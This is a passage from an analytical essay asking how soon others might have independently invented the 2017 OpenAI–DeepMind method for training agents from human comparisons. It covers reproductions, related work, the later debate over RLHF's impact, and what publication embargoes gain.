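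An idea could still have passed between the two groups in conversation without appearing in either reference list, because the groups were closely connected. Pieter Abbeel, another author of the 2016 paper, had also helped invent TRPO, the algorithm that trained the robots in the June paper. TRPO's first author, John Schulman, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both later co-wrote the June paper.

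Deep TAMER would probably have looked much the same without the June paper. Warnell and colleagues released Deep TAMER on 28 September 2017, 108 days after DeepMind's announcement, and they discuss the June method as similar work. But they cite mostly work on ratings, demonstrations and deep learning. They cite neither the Berkeley paper nor the earlier papers on comparisons by the Paris group and by Wilson and colleagues. This suggests that they started from TAMER and came across the June paper as related work.

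None of the obvious candidates counts as a rediscovery, because none is both independent of the June paper and essentially the same as its method.

| Work | Independent of the June paper? | Main difference from the June method |
|---|---|---|
| COACH, January 2017 | Yes | Ratings, and no reward model |
| Berkeley method, submitted by January 2017 | Yes | A weighted sum of hand-designed features instead of a deep network |
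| Deep TAMER, September 2017 | No, cites it | Ratings, and no planning ahead |
| T-REX, April 2019 | No, published 22 months later | Rankings of whole runs, collected in advance |
| PEBBLE, June 2021 | No, builds on it | A different learning algorithm and a period of free exploration |

The Berkeley work shows that two groups were independently teaching agents through comparisons in early 2017. But comparisons were already in use before the June method, which added a way to make them work with deep networks on large problems. The Berkeley group didn't attempt that.

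### One team instead of two rivals

OpenAI and DeepMind, the laboratories most likely to compete for the June result, worked on it together. Leike and colleagues called it the first result of the two laboratories' collaboration.

Each side had relevant experience. Shane Legg of DeepMind had co-written the laboratory's 2015 paper on learning Atari games from the screen. Jan Leike had co-written a 2016 workshop paper about agents that are penalized for observing a reward, which is close to the problem of scarce human feedback. Schulman had also helped build OpenAI Gym, the collection of tasks in which the June team ran its experiments. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who had published a method for inferring rewards from scores, read drafts of the June paper.

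If the two laboratories had worked separately and both had arrived at the method, that would have been the clearest evidence that it was easy to find. Their collaboration ruled out that evidence. It may also have made the method look harder to find than it was, because two likely inventors produced one joint result instead of two separate ones. But perhaps neither laboratory would have finished the project alone.

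### Three different waiting times

People who argue about how long a discovery stays with its inventors often mix up three intervals:

- *Independent invention* is the time until another group finds the method when the inventors have published nothing.
- *Reproduction* is the time from publication until somebody else gets the method to work.
- *Improvement* is the time from publication until another group does better.

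The available dates for the June method are for reproductions and improvements. OpenAI released code 52 days after the paper, but it was the inventors' own. Rahtz finished his partial reproduction no earlier than February 2018, about eight months after the paper. T-REX beat some of the Atari scores after 22 months, and PEBBLE taught the backflip with far fewer comparisons after 48 months.

Another laboratory could have invented the method independently in less than the eight months Rahtz needed to reproduce it, counting from the paper's publication, because it may have started work earlier. Inventing a method should take the same person more working time than copying it, but if another laboratory had been two months from finishing in June 2017, it would have had the method by August.

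The dates also depend on how motivated people were to do the work. Rahtz was learning a new skill in a side project. A well-staffed laboratory that badly needed the method might have reproduced it in weeks, but it would have had little reason to publish a plain replication. Eight months is therefore the time until one outsider finished, which may be much longer than a determined competitor would have needed.

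### The argument that someone else was close

The June method had few ingredients that nobody had published:

| Ingredient | Earlier source | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that converts comparisons into scores | Bradley and Terry | 1952 |
| Comparisons of short clips | Wilson and colleagues | 2012 |
| A similar way of choosing questions by the model's uncertainty | Daniel and colleagues | 2014 |
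| Learning algorithm for the robots (TRPO) | Schulman and colleagues | 2015 |
| Learning algorithm for Atari (A3C, on which A2C is based) | Mnih and colleagues | 2016 |
| Policy gradient methods trained on a changing reward | Ho and Ermon | 2016 |

Plenty of people might also have combined them. Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from ratings or rankings, with eight different first authors, and three of the papers date from 2016. They also place the June paper in a "recent trend" of scaling reward learning up to large deep networks, citing six examples from 2016 and 2017 that used demonstrations or other sources of information about the goal. Someone only had to combine the first group's learning from comparisons with the second group's use of deep networks.

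The sociologist Robert Merton gave a general reason to expect rivals when he argued in 1961 that several people independently making the same discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries with only one known discoverer merely looked like exceptions, because other researchers had been working toward the same result and stopped when they saw it in print.

Merton's argument fits the June case, but it is hard to test, because if no rival paper exists, the rival may have given up. But a group that had spent months on the same idea would have had good reason to publish anyway, perhaps as a variant or as concurrent work, and no such paper seems to have appeared. Warnell and colleagues looked for related work in September 2017 and named the June paper as the "one notable place" where researchers had studied deep learning together with human interaction. That is fair evidence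 that nobody else had published the combination by then, though it can't rule out an abandoned project.

The discovery was also harder than the list of ingredients makes it look. Nobody had that list of six before June 2017, and published methods could be combined in thousands of other ways, most of which wouldn't have worked.

### The argument that nobody was close

TRPO had also been available since 2015, so for about two years a group could have tried to train simulated robots on comparisons with a deep reward model. It wouldn't have had Ho and Ermon's evidence that policy gradient methods can cope with a changing reward, but it could have found that out by trying. Apparently nobody published such an attempt.

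Two years may sound like a long time for an obvious idea to go unused. But one waiting time tells us very little about the average. Suppose that in every month there is the same small chance that somebody finds the combination. If the average wait is μ months, then

P(nobody finds it within t months) = exp(−t/μ).

A single wait of 24 months is compatible with any average wait between 8 months and 39 years, if we exclude only the most extreme 5% at each end. With an average of 8 months, the chance of waiting at least 24 months is exp(−3), or about 5%. With an average of 39 years, the chance of a discovery within 24 months is also about 5%. These figures assume a constant chance of discovery, which is unrealistic because interest in deep reinforcement learning was growing quickly.

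Leike's doubts when he began working on the method are a better argument that it was difficult. In an interview with 80,000 Hours several years later, he recalled thinking at the start that there was a "more than even chance" that the team wouldn't get it to work so well in the time they had. He had experienced colleagues and the support of two laboratories, so someone with fewer resources might reasonably have given up or never started.

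His doubt was partly about the deadline, though. He could have thought the project would probably miss its deadline and still expected it to succeed a year later. He was also speaking from memory about a project that had gone well.

The June paper provides some support for his account, because Christiano and colleagues found several of their additions to the basic approach only through early experiments. If the method had needed all of these, a rival would have had to discover each one. But Rahtz managed without most of them, so the method depended on them less than the June paper suggested, at least for easy games.

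However, Rahtz knew that the method worked, which an independent inventor would not have known. When his agents failed for a couple of months, he could assume that the fault was in his own program and keep looking. A researcher trying the idea for the first time would have seen the same failures and might have concluded that deep networks can't learn a useful reward from so few comparisons. Knowing that the experiment had succeeded may have helped Rahtz more than any particular setting in the appendix.

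Lack of interest would also have delayed rediscovery. In a March 2018 interview, Leike described the work as a small step in a direction "that wasn't explored very much before" (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). He cared about it because he wanted to know how a very capable future system could learn what people value. Most researchers who trained agents on Atari games already had a score to train on and no reason to hide it from the agent.

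Several groups could probably have come up with the idea by 2017, but there's no sign that any of them was about to build a working system. Rediscovery would have been surprising within a few months but not within a few years, particularly as more groups began to use deep networks to learn rewards.

### The same question about language models

Researchers have argued more openly about the method's later use in training language models on human judgments. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on human feedback from 2017 to 2020 and discussed the objection that it had done more harm than good. His defence depends partly on what others would have done without his work.

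A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* raises the possibility of waiting "until people would do it anyway" and working in the meantime on approaches better suited to small models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argues instead that the work wasn't inevitable, because no other capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic built its own system for training on human feedback between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter puts this gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which makes the argument slightly stronger.

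Anthropic's system is an exception, but it doesn't weaken the argument much because it was hardly an independent discovery. Two of the June paper's six authors, Amodei and Tom Brown, were among Anthropic's founders.

But the example is about adoption, not rediscovery. The June paper had been public for three years when GPT-3 came out, so if other laboratories still didn't build such a system, it wasn't because the method was secret. They may have thought it wasn't worth the trouble, or they may not have had the people to do it. Without the paper, they would presumably have been even slower. A long wait for independent invention can therefore mean either that a method is hard to find or that few people are looking for it.

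Another participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that a competitor may not need the same method, and thinks that training ChatGPT to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Whether or not that's true of ChatGPT, D-REX was such a substitute in the older Atari experiments. It beat its best demonstration in most of the June games without anyone comparing clips. Keeping the June method secret would not have protected a laboratory from a rival who reached the same scores by another route.

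### What can one open case show about secrecy?

The question matters more in practice now that laboratories publish less. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that laboratories should guard their algorithmic ideas far more closely because these ideas are a large part of their lead. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that it considered strategic.

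What such an embargo gains depends on all the ways in which a rival could get the method. Let R be the time a rival needs to reproduce it after publication, S the length of the embargo, and W the wait for independent invention, counted from the day on which the laboratory would otherwise have published. If W is longer than R, then the embargo delays the rival by

min(S + R, W) − R.

Suppose a paper is embargoed for six months and a rival needs eight months to reproduce its method from the paper, as Rahtz did. If the rival would take two years to invent the method independently, the embargo delays them by the full six months. If they would take ten months, it delays them by only two. If they would take eight months or less, it doesn't delay them at all.

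The June case gives a rough estimate of R but almost no information about W, the number that matters most for a long period of secrecy. OpenAI and DeepMind published the method, its settings and code within two months. After that, outsiders could not verify that a group had invented the method independently, because the group could have read the paper.

The case does show that publishing a method doesn't immediately give others a working system. The method took little compute to run and used public benchmarks, yet Rahtz still lost months to bugs in his own program, and no paper can list the mistakes its readers will make. The practical skill of avoiding such mistakes stays with the inventors for a while, even if they publish everything else.

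Knowledge of how to make the method work doesn't stay with one employer. Leike was at DeepMind when he worked on the June paper and later joined OpenAI, and Amodei and Brown left OpenAI to start Anthropic. A secrecy policy that covered only papers would not have covered what they knew. Even if the two laboratories had kept the method secret in 2017, people who knew how to make it work would have been spread across three companies within a few years.

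Even the value of R may not apply to today's laboratories. In 2017 an Atari run was cheap enough for a student to attempt. When a method can only be tested on a very large model, far fewer people can try it, which would lengthen the delay. But those few work for competitors with much more money and a much stronger motive than Rahtz had, which would shorten it. The June case doesn't show which effect would be larger.

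The June method is also an unusual example. People still study it because it later became important for language models, and researchers try to reproduce important methods more often than obscure ones. A fair estimate would have to include published methods that nobody tried to rerun.

Measuring W would require a case in which a laboratory kept a working method secret and another group later published the same method. The laboratory would then have to disclose when its own version first worked and support that date with dated records. Several such cases, along with secret methods that nobody else ever found, would be far better evidence about the value of secrecy than any number of openly published methods like this one.
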